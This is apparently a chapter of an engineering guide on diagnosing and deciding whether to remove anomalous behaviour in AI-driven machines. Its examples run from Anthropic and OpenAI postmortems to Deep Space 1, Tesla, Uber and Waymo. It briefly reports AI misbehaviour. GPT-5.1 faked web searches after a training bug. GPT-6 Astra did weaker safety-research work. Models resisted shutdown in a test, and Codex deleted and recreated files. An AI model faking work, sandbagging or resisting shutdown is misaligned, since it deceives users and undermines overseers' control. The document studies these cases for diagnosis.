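A machine can also seem to develop a new character even when its learned controller hasn't changed. In August 2025, users reported that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the decline to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

The first began on 5 August, when 0.8 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse, and it peaked two days later at 16 percent of the model's requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

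The second fault began on 25 August, when a wrong setting on one type of server occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so a reply in English might contain a Thai greeting.

The third was the hardest to find. A language model generates text by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among the likeliest. Anthropic's software did some of these calculations at lower precision than others, so different parts of the system could identify different tokens as the likeliest. Sometimes they dropped the likeliest token altogether. Engineers had added a workaround for the dropped tokens in December 2024.

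In August 2025, they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether it did depended on which operations ran before or after it and even on whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

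Such erratic behaviour is easy to mistake for the randomness of a learned system. Anthropic's tests didn't help much, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The engineers could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there as a precaution.

Comparing Claude's behaviour on Anthropic's own service with its behaviour on Amazon's and Google's would have pointed towards a fault fairly early, because a disposition stored in the model should have appeared wherever the model ran. The second and third faults didn't affect Amazon's or Google's service, and misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's. A robotics team can make the same comparison by running one controller file on several robots.

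The timing of the complaints was less helpful. They increased over several weeks because new faults appeared and traffic shifted, but a learned habit might also grow over several rounds of training. A gradual rise is therefore only weak evidence of learning.

In the spring of 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed a change in behaviour that looked like a learned disposition but may have come from changes to the product. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found Claude moving from researching a problem before editing code towards editing straight away. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the wider complaints to three product changes: a new default setting made the model reason less, a bug kept deleting its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and a new instruction limited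 how much it wrote. InfoQ notes that this account closely fits the symptoms Laurenzo found, though it doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

Two unrelated experiments had hidden the deletion bug from Anthropic's staff, many of whom were also using a different version of the tool from the one customers had. The team took more than a week to find the cause. To check the instructions, they removed one line at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed that the line limiting length reduced performance by 3 percent. Weeks of earlier testing had found no problem with that line, so swapping a component helps to find a fault only if the tests that follow can detect the fault's effects.

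### When there is no single culprit

Sometimes the steps turn up several small causes. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes a week-long search after users complained that Codex had got worse. Engineers made all employees use the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 optional switches from the software. They tested different hardware, program versions and instructions separately. The model performed slightly worse on some older hardware and in long sessions where it had to summarise the conversation repeatedly to save space.

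They found no single large cause, but they did explain one symptom. Codex sometimes switched languages mid-sentence, for instance from English to Korean, because a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose had pushed it into sequences unlike those in its training. This affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Codex's stray Korean and Anthropic's stray Thai both came from faults in the surrounding software, although they look like quirks of a model trained on many languages.

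Another complaint did concern the model's own behaviour. When Codex failed to apply a change to a file, it sometimes deleted the file and created it again, which could lose work if the process stopped halfway. OpenAI planned to train this out of future models and meanwhile to limit risky sequences of edits. Because the complaints had different causes, a single explanation would have been wrong for at least some of them.

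The search also missed a regression, which johnzfitch, an outside developer, traces in *Ghost in the Codex Machine* to a security change that first reached users on 1 October 2025. OpenAI had compared versions from before and after that date and found equal performance on its tests. johnzfitch reported the cause in January 2026, with steps to reproduce it. A conclusion that no large fault exists should therefore stay provisional, especially if users with unusual setups keep complaining.

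### Checking a diagnosis by prediction

A fault in training can create a disposition. Jayjader, a forum user, quotes an OpenAI account of "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1. A bug during training had rewarded superficial use of web tools, so the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

Calculator hacking later became a test of how well developers can predict such behaviour. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted several kinds of misbehaviour in these replies. After the new model's release, they used the same grader on real conversations and compared the rates.

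The method was good at predicting large changes. The researchers could compare it with an older test in 13 cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between models. The forecast got the direction right in 12 of them, and the older test was right in 7. Across all the kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, the forecast was right 84 percent of the time. But their forecast for GPT-5.4 was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same.

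For calculator hacking, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The main reason seems to be that the simulation, including its tools, differed from the real system. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real system, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

A robot's tools and surroundings are hard to copy on a test bench. If a predicted behaviour fails to appear there, the diagnosis may be wrong, or the bench may lack whatever triggers the behaviour. The team should repeat the test on the real machine, with suitable precautions, before rejecting the diagnosis.

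Testing a prediction also requires a comparison in which little besides the suspected cause changes. OpenAI exposed GPT-6 Astra's weaker work on safety research by changing only the names, comments and documentation in otherwise identical coding tasks, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A robotics team could likewise keep the shelf, cup and path the same and change only the reason given for fetching the cup.

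### Writing up a case

Diagnoses are more useful if other teams can compare them. *M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a standard report for behavioural problems in AI models, based on the case reports that doctors write about individual patients. The report has 13 sections, including the original complaint, the model's history, the findings, a proposed diagnosis, alternative diagnoses, treatment and follow-up.

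The report also assesses the case along four axes: the model's "core" (its default behaviour from training), its "shell" (the instructions it has received), whether the two reinforce or oppose each other, and the context, such as the task, the hardware and the model's memory. It grades the evidence separately, on a scale from 1 for anecdotes and self-reports to 4 for a controlled experiment that another group has replicated.

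The form records the complaint separately from the diagnosis, as a good anomaly log does. Its compulsory section on rival diagnoses is also worth copying, because the team has to consider at least one other cause. The form is less useful for ordinary faults. For example, Anthropic's misrouted requests would fall under "context", together with the task and the conversation so far. A robotics team would need separate entries for sensors, motors, wiring and code.

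Jeong illustrates the format with 20 cases, and most of the evidence is thin. Eight cases come from one AI agent's reports about itself on a social platform. In one, which Jeong calls "Clarification Aversion Syndrome", the agent reported receiving 76 ambiguous instructions in a month and asking no questions about them. "Completion Bias", "Deferral Decay" and "Calibration Decay" also come from this agent's reports, and Jeong concedes that all four may be aspects of one pattern. One research group documented all 20 cases, and nobody has independently replicated any of them under the scheme.

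The one case with a controlled experiment involved swapping a component, the instructions. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a game in which each could cooperate with the other or betray it. With no special instructions, they cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds. When Jeong told one to be aggressive and the other never to lose, cooperation fell to about 20 percent. The model was the same in both conditions, so the instructions caused the change. Each condition had only ten matches, but the difference is large.

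Jeong's ranking of five games by how strongly instructions affect play is much less convincing. The measured changes were 0.22 in Avalon, 0.22 in Codenames and 0.24 in chess. After rescaling they became 0.58, 0.35 and 0.10, so chess had the largest raw change but the lowest score of the three. Jeong warns against comparing the exact numbers but maintains that the order is robust. The raw changes give little support for that order, at least among these three games.

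### Whether "disposition" explains anything

Saying that a model mentions goblins because it has a disposition to mention goblins only repeats the observation. A student doctor in a Molière play makes the same mistake when he explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A team that is satisfied with such an explanation may never look for the reward that caused the habit. Medical-sounding names such as "syndrome" add to the problem because they make a description sound like a discovery.

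Calling an anomaly a disposition is useful when it leads to a prediction that a rival explanation doesn't make. If the model had learned a general habit, the goblins would be expected to turn up elsewhere too, as they did, whereas if the Nerdy instructions were to blame, the goblins would be expected to disappear once the instructions were gone. Neither prediction requires knowing how the network stores the habit. A useful claim about a disposition should therefore specify the behaviour, the range of situations and the approximate rate, so that a test can prove it wrong.

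*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an unexpected action does not prove that a system has acquired a different objective. The designers may have specified the task badly, or the system may have learned the wrong behaviour or carried out the right one unreliably. Training a system with a reward does not prove that the finished system tries to maximise that reward either. For example, a robot that keeps opening the wrong drawer may have learned to pull the nearest handle, without having any goal that concerns the drawer's contents.

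A dispute about shutdown shows how hard it can be to tell a fault from a learned disposition. Palisade Research reported that some models resisted being shut down in a test environment, which raised the possibility that they were trying to preserve themselves. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in that environment and concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance stopped.

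Not everyone accepted that ambiguous instructions were the best explanation. One commenter on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* suggested that the model may recognise that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, without this being enough to make it override an explicit order. Another disagreed, and distinguished between resisting shutdown to complete the present task and resisting it because staying on is useful for goals in general. On this view, the experiment adds little evidence of a general tendency towards self-preservation.

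DeepMind's simpler explanation seems better for this case because it accounts for both the resistance and its disappearance. But carrying on with a task despite a signal to stop is still a disposition, and it would be dangerous in a machine that works near people, whatever the motive.

The clear instruction can't separate the two ideas, because a model could obey it under either one. A better test would be to send the shutdown signal after the task is complete, with the original ambiguous wording. A model that resists only to finish its work should then let the shutdown go ahead. Developers can test a delivery robot that ignores a stop command in the same way, by giving the command once before it drops off its load and once afterwards.

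## Deciding whether to remove a behaviour

A delivery robot that ignores a stop command near people needs correcting, whatever the diagnosis. Most anomalies are harder to judge. Changing the machine takes work and can break something else, and some odd behaviour is worth keeping. A team can work through six questions in this order:

1. How bad could one occurrence be? Consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the usual one.
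2. How often will it happen in the use that remains? A fault that appears once in 1,000 hours hardly matters to a prototype with ten hours of trials left.
3. Does the team know the cause? If not, the rate so far may not hold under new conditions.
4. What would a fix cost, and what might it break?
5. Is the behaviour useful?
6. Who bears the risk, and have they agreed to it?

### Weighing the fix against the behaviour

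Removing a behaviour is worthwhile if

expected harm avoided > cost of the fix + expected harm the fix introduces.

The harm a fix is expected to prevent is the expected number of occurrences, times the average harm of each, times the share of them the fix would prevent. If the behaviour is useful, losing that benefit counts against the fix.

Suppose a hospital is trying out delivery robots that turn too tightly and sometimes clip a trolley. The numbers are illustrative. Each robot has 300 hours of the trial left and clips something once every 500 hours, at an average cost of $400. Retraining would cost $3,000 and prevent 90 percent of the clips. It would also have a 10 percent chance of introducing a new fault, which would do $1,000 of damage per robot before the trial ended.

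| | 20 robots | 200 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Expected clips without a fix | 12 | 120 |
| Harm avoided by retraining | $4,320 | $43,200 |
| Cost of retraining | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Expected harm from a new fault | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Result | Leave it, by $680 | Fix it, by $20,200 |

Retraining saves money if the team has at least 26 robots, because the team pays for it only once, however many robots it has. If the tight turns also saved $50 of staff time per robot, retraining would save money only with 46 or more.

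These figures leave out injuries. If one clip in 1,000 hurt a patient, and the hospital counted an injury as $1 million, the average harm of a clip would rise from $400 to $1,400. Retraining would then avoid about $15,000 of harm even with 20 robots, and would clearly be worth it unless the new fault could also hurt people. The decision can therefore depend on the number the team knows least about. It makes sense to repeat the calculation with a low and a high value for each uncertain number, and to investigate any number that changes the decision.

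Besides retraining the robots or doing nothing, the team could slow them down at corners or keep them out of the busiest corridors. It should estimate the benefits and drawbacks of each option separately.

### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA had to make such a decision about Deep Space 1, a spacecraft 122 million kilometres away. It had launched the previous October to test new technologies, including the Remote Agent, a set of programs that could run the spacecraft from a list of goals. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an "executive" issued the commands, and a third program diagnosed failures. Engineers had written the Remote Agent's rules and models by hand, so it had no learned controller.

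*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) describes how the team tested the Remote Agent. Realistic test beds were scarce, and each run on one took hours or days. The team therefore tried most variations on simpler, faster test beds, and removed between 100 and 200 bugs in 18 months. As a safeguard, it also designed the system so that a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection, would disable the Remote Agent completely.

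The Remote Agent took control at about 11 a.m. on Monday 17 May. As a test, the operations team made the camera appear to be stuck on, and the Remote Agent drew up a new plan that allowed for the extra power use. It had met about 70 percent of the experiment's objectives by early Tuesday, when its executive stopped issuing commands while the ion engine was running.

The spacecraft was otherwise healthy, so the team did not have to rush. Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, recounts that they sent commands to learn more about the software's state before doing anything that might change it. Some of the replies helped to identify the cause. The team stopped the experiment late that afternoon. A back-up command, which the Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine, turned the engine off.

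The cause was a gap between two steps in the code. One task checked a counter for new signals and, if none had arrived, went to sleep until the next one. In flight, a signal arrived after the check but before the task fell asleep, so the task missed it. The other task was waiting for a signal from the sleeping one, so both waited indefinitely, a condition called deadlock. The usual remedy is to make the check and the wait a single step that nothing can interrupt.

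The team wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it. According to Havelund and colleagues, the patch had not been tested enough, and the managers thought the deadlock was very unlikely to recur. On Friday 21 May, the Remote Agent flew the spacecraft for six more hours with the bug still in place and met the remaining objectives.

### Why leaving the bug was reasonable

The probability of a second deadlock is debatable. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a news release from the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, quotes the computer scientist Nicola Muscettola, who recalled about 3,000 runs on Earth without this bug. By the rule of three, that puts the rate below 0.1 percent per run, yet the bug appeared on the first run in space. Havelund and colleagues have a better explanation than very bad luck. The order in which tasks run is highly sensitive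 to the operating system and to whatever else is running, and both differ between a test bed and a spacecraft. The runs on Earth were therefore a poor guide to the risk on Friday.

The flight suggests a much higher risk. The Remote Agent had run for about 20 hours when it blocked. If deadlocks occurred at random, once every 20 hours on average, the chance of another within six hours would be 1 − e^(−6/20), or 26 percent. Including the 300 hours of system tests gives one deadlock in 320 hours, and a chance of about 2 percent. The engineers knew exactly what timing the deadlock required, which is better evidence than these crude counts, but a single occurrence is consistent with a wide range of rates.

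The single-command shutdown made even the higher figure tolerable, because a second deadlock would probably have ended only the experiment. Without it, the mission would have risked the spacecraft on a controller that might stop responding, when a radio signal took over 13 minutes to make the round trip.

The shutdown command would also have limited the damage from a bad patch. But the deadlock needed an unlucky coincidence, while a mistake in the patch might have stopped the executive every time, and the team had little time to rule that out. On the Wednesday, Rayman wrote that the team could not fix the bug and still continue that week.

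The short remaining run mattered just as much. If NASA had wanted the Remote Agent to fly the spacecraft for a year, at one deadlock per 320 hours it would have deadlocked about 27 times, and finishing the tests on the patch would have been well worth the effort. The patch might have been perfect in both cases, with only the remaining hours of use being different.

Friday's success is weak evidence that the managers chose well. Even with a 26 percent risk of deadlock, the run would have gone smoothly about three times in four.

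### The same mistake two years earlier

Some of the same NASA researchers had already found this kind of error in April and May 1997 using a model checker, a program that works through every order in which the tasks in a simplified model can run. They spent about 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of the executive's code to a 500-line model, and another week checking it. They found five errors, including one that let a task miss information that arrived after the task checked for updates but before it went to sleep.

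The code that failed in flight was in another part of the executive, which programmers wrote after the 1997 check ended. Havelund and colleagues point out that the check was a trial of the method, and that they had neither been asked to examine everything nor had the resources to do so. After the failure, they gave themselves a weekend to find the bug without knowing where it was. Some of them recognised the pattern from 1997 as they read the code, and the team confirmed the deadlock with the model checker on Sunday.

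The value of fixing a fault therefore includes any further problems the team can prevent by looking for the same mistake elsewhere. In this case, the team would have had to keep looking as programmers added code. Searching can be quick once people know what to look for. In 1999, building a model of the suspicious section took about two hours.

### Most faults hardly ever cause a failure

Developers with a long list of known faults can't fix all of them at once, and many may not be worth fixing. Ed Adams of IBM showed this in 1984 with several years of failure reports from nine of the company's most widely used software products. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, reprint the data, sorted by how long one user would have to run the software, on average, before meeting a given fault. Combining their eight groups into four gives:

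| Average time before one user meets the fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 5 years | 1.4 percent | 53.7 percent |
| 16 to 50 years | 7.7 percent | 31.0 percent |
| 158 to 500 years | 29.3 percent | 12.3 percent |
| 1,580 to 5,000 years | 61.6 percent | 2.9 percent |

*Software Metrics Programs*, an introduction to measuring software quality, notes that in each of nine products, about a third of the known faults took more than 5,000 years of use, on average, to cause a failure.

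Adams was interested in preventive fixes, which customers install before a fault causes them trouble. If a product had 1,000 faults with the rates in the table, one user would meet about 8.4 failures a year. Fixing the 14 most frequent faults would prevent 4.5 of them, and fixing the 616 rarest would prevent only 0.25. Each fix would therefore prevent one failure every three years for a frequent fault and one every 2,500 years for a rare one.

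If each fix has a 1 percent chance of introducing a fault that causes one failure a year, it adds 0.01 failures a year on average. That is small compared with the benefit of removing a frequent fault, but it is 25 times what the user gains from removing one of the rarest. The 1 percent figure is again illustrative, but Cobb and Mills report that Adams traced most failures to attempts to fix earlier ones.

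Frequent faults also tend to show up first, so a customer should install the early fixes for a new product promptly. Later, when most new fixes are for faults that hardly anyone meets, it is usually better to install a fix only after its fault causes trouble. A prototype's developers can follow the same policy by first fixing whatever recurs in realistic use.

The total number of bugs found in a component is a poor guide to how many will appear later. In one large telecommunications system, according to *Software Metrics Programs*, about 80 percent of the faults found before release were in modules that had none afterwards. Good testing may explain this for some of those modules.

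Adams's figures are an imperfect guide to AI-driven machines. They give every failure equal weight, so a misprinted report would count as much as a lost database, but a rare fault that could kill someone needs fixing however little it adds to the total. The figures also come from conventional software, in which programmers could repair one fault at a time. Retraining a controller to remove one rare behaviour may change hundreds of common ones, which if anything strengthens the case for leaving rare, harmless behaviours alone.

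### Anomalies that nobody can explain

Deciding whether to remove a behaviour is hardest when its cause is unknown, because the team can't tell whether it will keep occurring at the same rate and may not be able to tell whether a fix worked. An unexplained anomaly may also stop appearing for a while, and the team may then close the report and forget about it.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran Deep Space 1, developed a rating system that guards against this. NASA's *Risk Rating of Problem/Failure Reports* describes how engineers give each report two numbers. One rates the effect the problem would have had in flight: 1 for negligible, 2 for significant and 3 for major or catastrophic. Engineers ignore redundancy here, so a broken sensor gets the same rating whether or not the spacecraft carries a spare. The other number rates how well they understand the cause and how far they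 trust the correction:

| Rating | Cause | Correction | "Red Flag" if the effect is 2 or 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known | Certain to work | No |
| 2 | Unknown | Certain to work | No |
| 3 | Known | Uncertain | Yes |
| 4 | Unknown | Uncertain | Yes |

A Red Flag report can be closed only if the project manager signs a written explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report then comes up again at later reviews. Fewer than 5 percent of reports go through this process, so managers can give each one proper attention. A report that has been open for 60 days without a rating must be rated.

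By these criteria, Mars Pathfinder's resets would have been a clear Red Flag before landing. Nobody knew the cause or had a correction, so they would have rated a 4, and delaying a day's work is probably a significant effect. The Remote Agent's deadlock before Friday's run would have rated a 3, since the team understood it and left it in place. A team could reasonably have accepted both risks, but the rating ensures that somebody does so knowingly.

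The weak point is the rating of 2, which applies when engineers don't know the cause of a problem but are certain that their correction works. Such certainty is sometimes possible, for instance if they replace an entire unit. But NASA's *Pre-Flight Problem/Failure Reporting Procedures* (1996), which describes the version used at the agency's Goddard Space Flight Center, states that such a problem may recur, and still doesn't red-flag it. Goddard has since become stricter. NASA's *Guideline for Forming and Operating Failure Review Boards and Anomaly Review Boards* (2019) applies the red flag to any reported failure that the team can't reproduce, or whose root cause it can't determine or correct.

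The stricter rule is better for learned controllers. If retraining stops a robot from veering left and nobody knows why it veered, the same tendency may return as a different movement. Someone outside the project should also review the case. NASA's *Problem/Failure Report Independent Review/Approval* requires an independent review of every report with an unknown cause, partly because a problem in one component can affect others.

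The Goddard guideline also covers fixes that are too risky to make. In those cases, the team records the risk and takes it to the project's risk board. A prototype team of five people has no risk board, but it can keep a one-page list of the anomalies it has decided to accept and have a named person sign each entry.

### When the behaviour is intended

A team may never consider removing a behaviour that it added on purpose. In October 2020, Tesla released a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software with a "rolling stop" feature, which let the car pass through some all-way stops (junctions where every driver has to stop before entering) without stopping completely. Electrek (2022) reports that the feature went mostly unnoticed until the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, met Tesla about it on 10 January 2022. Tesla decided on a recall a week later.

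NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* lists seven conditions for a rolling stop:

- The driver had switched the feature on.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 miles per hour.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was good enough.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

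Tesla's "rolling stop" feature was clearly deliberate. Yet in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, Tesla announced that it "has decided that a defect" related to safety existed. The recall covered 53,822 cars, according to NHTSA. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, Tesla promised a software update from early February that would switch the feature off.

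Tesla had evidently tried to limit rolling stops to safe situations, and many human drivers make them. But the conditions it set depend on the car recognising its surroundings correctly, a flaw that The Drive touched on. A full stop is most valuable when the car fails to do so. If it misses a cyclist, it treats the junction as clear and rolls through without braking for the cyclist.

The people in the car presumably saved a few seconds at each junction, while cyclists and pedestrians bore much of the added risk without being asked. A cost–benefit sum doesn't show this imbalance because it adds everyone's gains and losses together. The same problem arises at the hospital with the 20 robots, which saves $680 by leaving the tight turns alone but exposes patients in the corridors to the risk. When a behaviour puts people outside the project at risk, the team should not decide alone whether to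 keep it, even if the sum favours keeping it.

The law can also settle whether to remove a behaviour. Most American states require a full stop at a stop sign, as The Drive notes, so the rolling-stop feature broke traffic law in most of the country by design. It was also easy to remove, because programmers had written it as a separate feature that they could disable. If a controller had learned to roll through stop signs by imitating human drivers, there might have been no separate feature to disable.

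### Rare behaviour in a growing fleet

Koopman's heavy-tail argument, that many rare dangers can add up to a large one, is one reason not to accept rarity as an excuse for leaving a behaviour alone. Developers who want to leave it alone often give that excuse and add that the behaviour has never hurt anyone.

A team can't determine the total risk by judging each behaviour separately. It needs a limit on the total risk it will accept, and each behaviour it leaves in place counts towards that limit. In the JPL system, NASA expects managers to assess all Red Flag reports together as well as individually.

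A behaviour may also have caused no harm so far only by luck. The robotaxi in Austin that drove past a stopped school bus did something dangerous whether or not a child was about to cross. Suppose the hospital's robots have clipped 100 trolleys without hurting anyone. By the rule of three, the team can conclude only that fewer than about 3 percent of clips cause an injury. At $1 million per injury, the average clip could still cost up to $30,000, which is 75 times the $400 in the original calculation.

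It helps to ask what prevented the harm. On Deep Space 1, the back-up command turned off the engine, and engineers could expect it to work again. If harm was avoided only because nobody happened to be standing nearby, the team should rate the occurrence by the harm it could have caused.

Rarity is even less reassuring when the number of machines is growing. A fault that one user would meet every 5,000 years, like the rarest in Adams's data, appears twice a year among 10,000 users. In February 2023, about a year after the rolling-stop recall, Tesla again recalled every car with the test software, and by then the number had grown to 362,758. The software could misbehave around junctions, for instance by going straight on from a turn-only lane, and it didn't always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

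The fleet had become 6.7 times as large. A behaviour that injured one person per 100,000 car-years would have caused about one injury every two years in the smaller fleet and more than three a year in the larger one, even though the risk per car was the same.

The rule therefore needs a forecast of the fleet. The expected number of occurrences is the rate per machine times all the machine-hours until the next chance to fix the problem, including those of machines not yet built. If a fleet grows at a steady percentage from N₀ to N₁ machines in a year, it accumulates

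(N₁ − N₀) / ln(N₁/N₀)

machine-years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For Tesla's two figures, this comes to about 162,000 car-years. A team that assumed the fleet would stay at 53,822 cars would have underestimated the exposure by a factor of three.

A larger fleet doesn't always make a fix more worthwhile. The development cost is spread over more machines, but any harm the fix introduces also grows with the fleet. If retraining did more damage per robot than the tight turns do, it would be a bad idea even for 20 robots, and the net harm would be greater with 20,000.

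Harm can also grow faster than the number of machines, because identical software may react to an event in the same way everywhere. One robotaxi stopping in a traffic lane is a nuisance, but when more than 100 stopped in Wuhan on one night, they stranded passengers in moving traffic. If a shared event, such as a power cut or a lost connection, could trigger a behaviour, the team should estimate the harm of many machines doing it at once.

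A team that decides to leave a behaviour alone should therefore state the largest fleet to which the decision applies. In the hospital example, the team might write "acceptable up to 25 robots" and repeat the calculation before buying the 26th.

### Keeping a useful surprise

Deep Space 1 also produced an anomaly that its team was happy to accept. The Remote Agent's first plan was not the one the team expected. Rayman explains that the spacecraft's file for choosing asteroids differed from the one on the ground. The planner had made a sensible plan from the file it had, and the spacecraft carried it out.

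Rayman reasonably took this as a sign of the planner's robustness, but the mismatched files were still a configuration fault. Another mismatch might have led to a formally valid plan that was harmful in space. A team can keep a behaviour and still correct the mistake that revealed it.

With learned controllers, a useful surprise may be a better method than anyone had thought of, like AlphaGo's 37th move, or a shortcut that happens to score well. It can stay if it passes these checks:

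- The team can explain it well enough to predict where it stops working, and has tested cases on both sides of that boundary. Watson and Ficici could do this for their spinning robots, because they knew which connection strengths made spinning reliable.
- It achieves the real goal by a measurement that played no part in training. The tokamak controller held its plasma stable, but a strain gauge would have given a different verdict from the reward.
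- Something outside the learned controller limits the worst outcome, and the team has tested that limit while the behaviour was happening.
- It is legal, and the people exposed to it would have no good reason to object.
- The team has added it to the specification, with a test that shows if it disappears or starts to appear in other situations.
- A named person reviews the permission on a fixed date, and sooner if the controller, the surroundings or the size of the fleet changes.

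The rolling stop would have failed these checks because it was illegal, even if it worked well. InnoCube's ability to cope with unresponsive wheels would probably pass most of them, but its team would first have to find out how long the wheels can stay unresponsive before the controller loses its aim.

The hardest case is a behaviour that works well but nobody can explain. Banning it would defeat much of the purpose of training a controller. A reasonable compromise is to allow it only where a failure would do little harm, such as in an empty warehouse at night, and to keep looking for the explanation. Goddard's older procedure lists what to consider before carrying on after an unexplained failure, and the same considerations apply here: how many problems there have been and how serious they were, how quickly the team could diagnose another, what continuing might damage, and what would be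 lost by stopping.

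## Removing a behaviour and checking that it is gone

Once a team has decided to remove a behaviour, it can change the code, retrain the controller, add an instruction or a rule, narrow the operating limits, or take the machine out of service. Remedies that address the cause take longer than those that leave it in place, and often remove only part of it.

### Where a remedy can act

| Where the remedy acts | How fast it works (roughly) | What it leaves in place | How it tends to fail |
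|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Hours to weeks | Whatever the controller has learned | It adds a new fault or repairs only one of several causes |
| Training environment | Days to months | Differences from the real world that nobody has modelled | The controller learns to exploit another gap |
| Reward | Days to months | Old habits, if training continues from the old controller | The new reward has its own loophole |
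| Training data | Days to months | Bad examples in other datasets | The new examples are too few or too narrow |
| Instruction to the model | Minutes | The learned tendency | The model doesn't follow it |
| Rule outside the model | Hours to weeks | The learned tendency | The rule misses the situation or blocks a necessary action |
| Operating limits | Hours | The behaviour | The dangerous condition occurs inside the limits |
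| Withdrawal | Minutes to hours | Everything | The machine comes back unchanged |

Retraining can address the right cause and still not fully remove a behaviour. Cowling's trimmed recordings addressed the cause directly, but the arm still failed to start in one attempt in ten. When developers close one gap in the environment, agents may find another, as OpenAI saw with its hide-and-seek agents. A habit can also reappear in a later model, as the goblins did in GPT-5.5.

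Rare behaviours are particularly hard to train away. If a robot does something dangerous once in 10,000 practice runs, a new penalty for it applies just as rarely and hardly changes the controller. The team can start many runs in the situation that triggers the behaviour, but then the controller may overreact. A car that practises mostly with stopped school buses might learn to stop for parked ones too, so the team also has to test for the opposite mistake.

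An instruction is part of the model's input, and the model may not act on it. Six versions of robot models all moved without a task after being told not to. A rule in separate software, such as the block that kept the tokamak controller away from the wrong coils, works whatever the model has learned. But that software needs its own way of recognising when the rule applies. For example, a rule against passing a school bus with flashing lights won't work if the car's cameras don't detect the lights.

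Combining a fast remedy with a slow one usually makes sense. The team first restricts or withdraws the machine, then repairs the cause, tests the repair with somebody ready to take over, and only then lifts the restriction. The supervised tests matter because keeping the machine away from the problem doesn't show whether the machine can now handle it.

### A delay that held back the brakes

Fixing a nuisance can disable something vital. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Braking hard for a false alarm is dangerous, so Uber's software held back hard braking for one second when it detected an emergency, according to the 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the person behind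 the wheel time to take over.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and did not predict her path correctly. It identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The delay took up one second of that time, in which a car at 40 miles per hour travels about 18 metres. The safety driver had been looking at a phone.

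The delay did not fix the poor recognition that caused the false alarms, and it relied on the driver as a backup. A team that measured only needless braking would have judged the delay a success. The team also needed to measure how late the car braked for real people. Uber removed the delay after the crash.

### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and every American state requires other vehicles to stop for those signals. According to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), the car passed close to where pupils were getting off. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October.

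Waymo later explained the cause in a filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August, which reached most cars in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path. The features had not caused this before that change.

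Waymo's engineers found the problem in October while analysing a rise in such incidents. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to issue a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo rolled it out in stages from 5 to 17 November. The fix made the vehicles prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of its way.

Austin's school district had meanwhile been collecting videos from cameras on its buses. Waymo assured the district in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November that it had documented 19 violations that school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. Government Technology's *Waymo Taxis Recalled After Passing School Bus Stop Signs* (2025) quotes the reply's description of a car that passed a bus while a pupil who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving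 during the hours when pupils get on and off buses.

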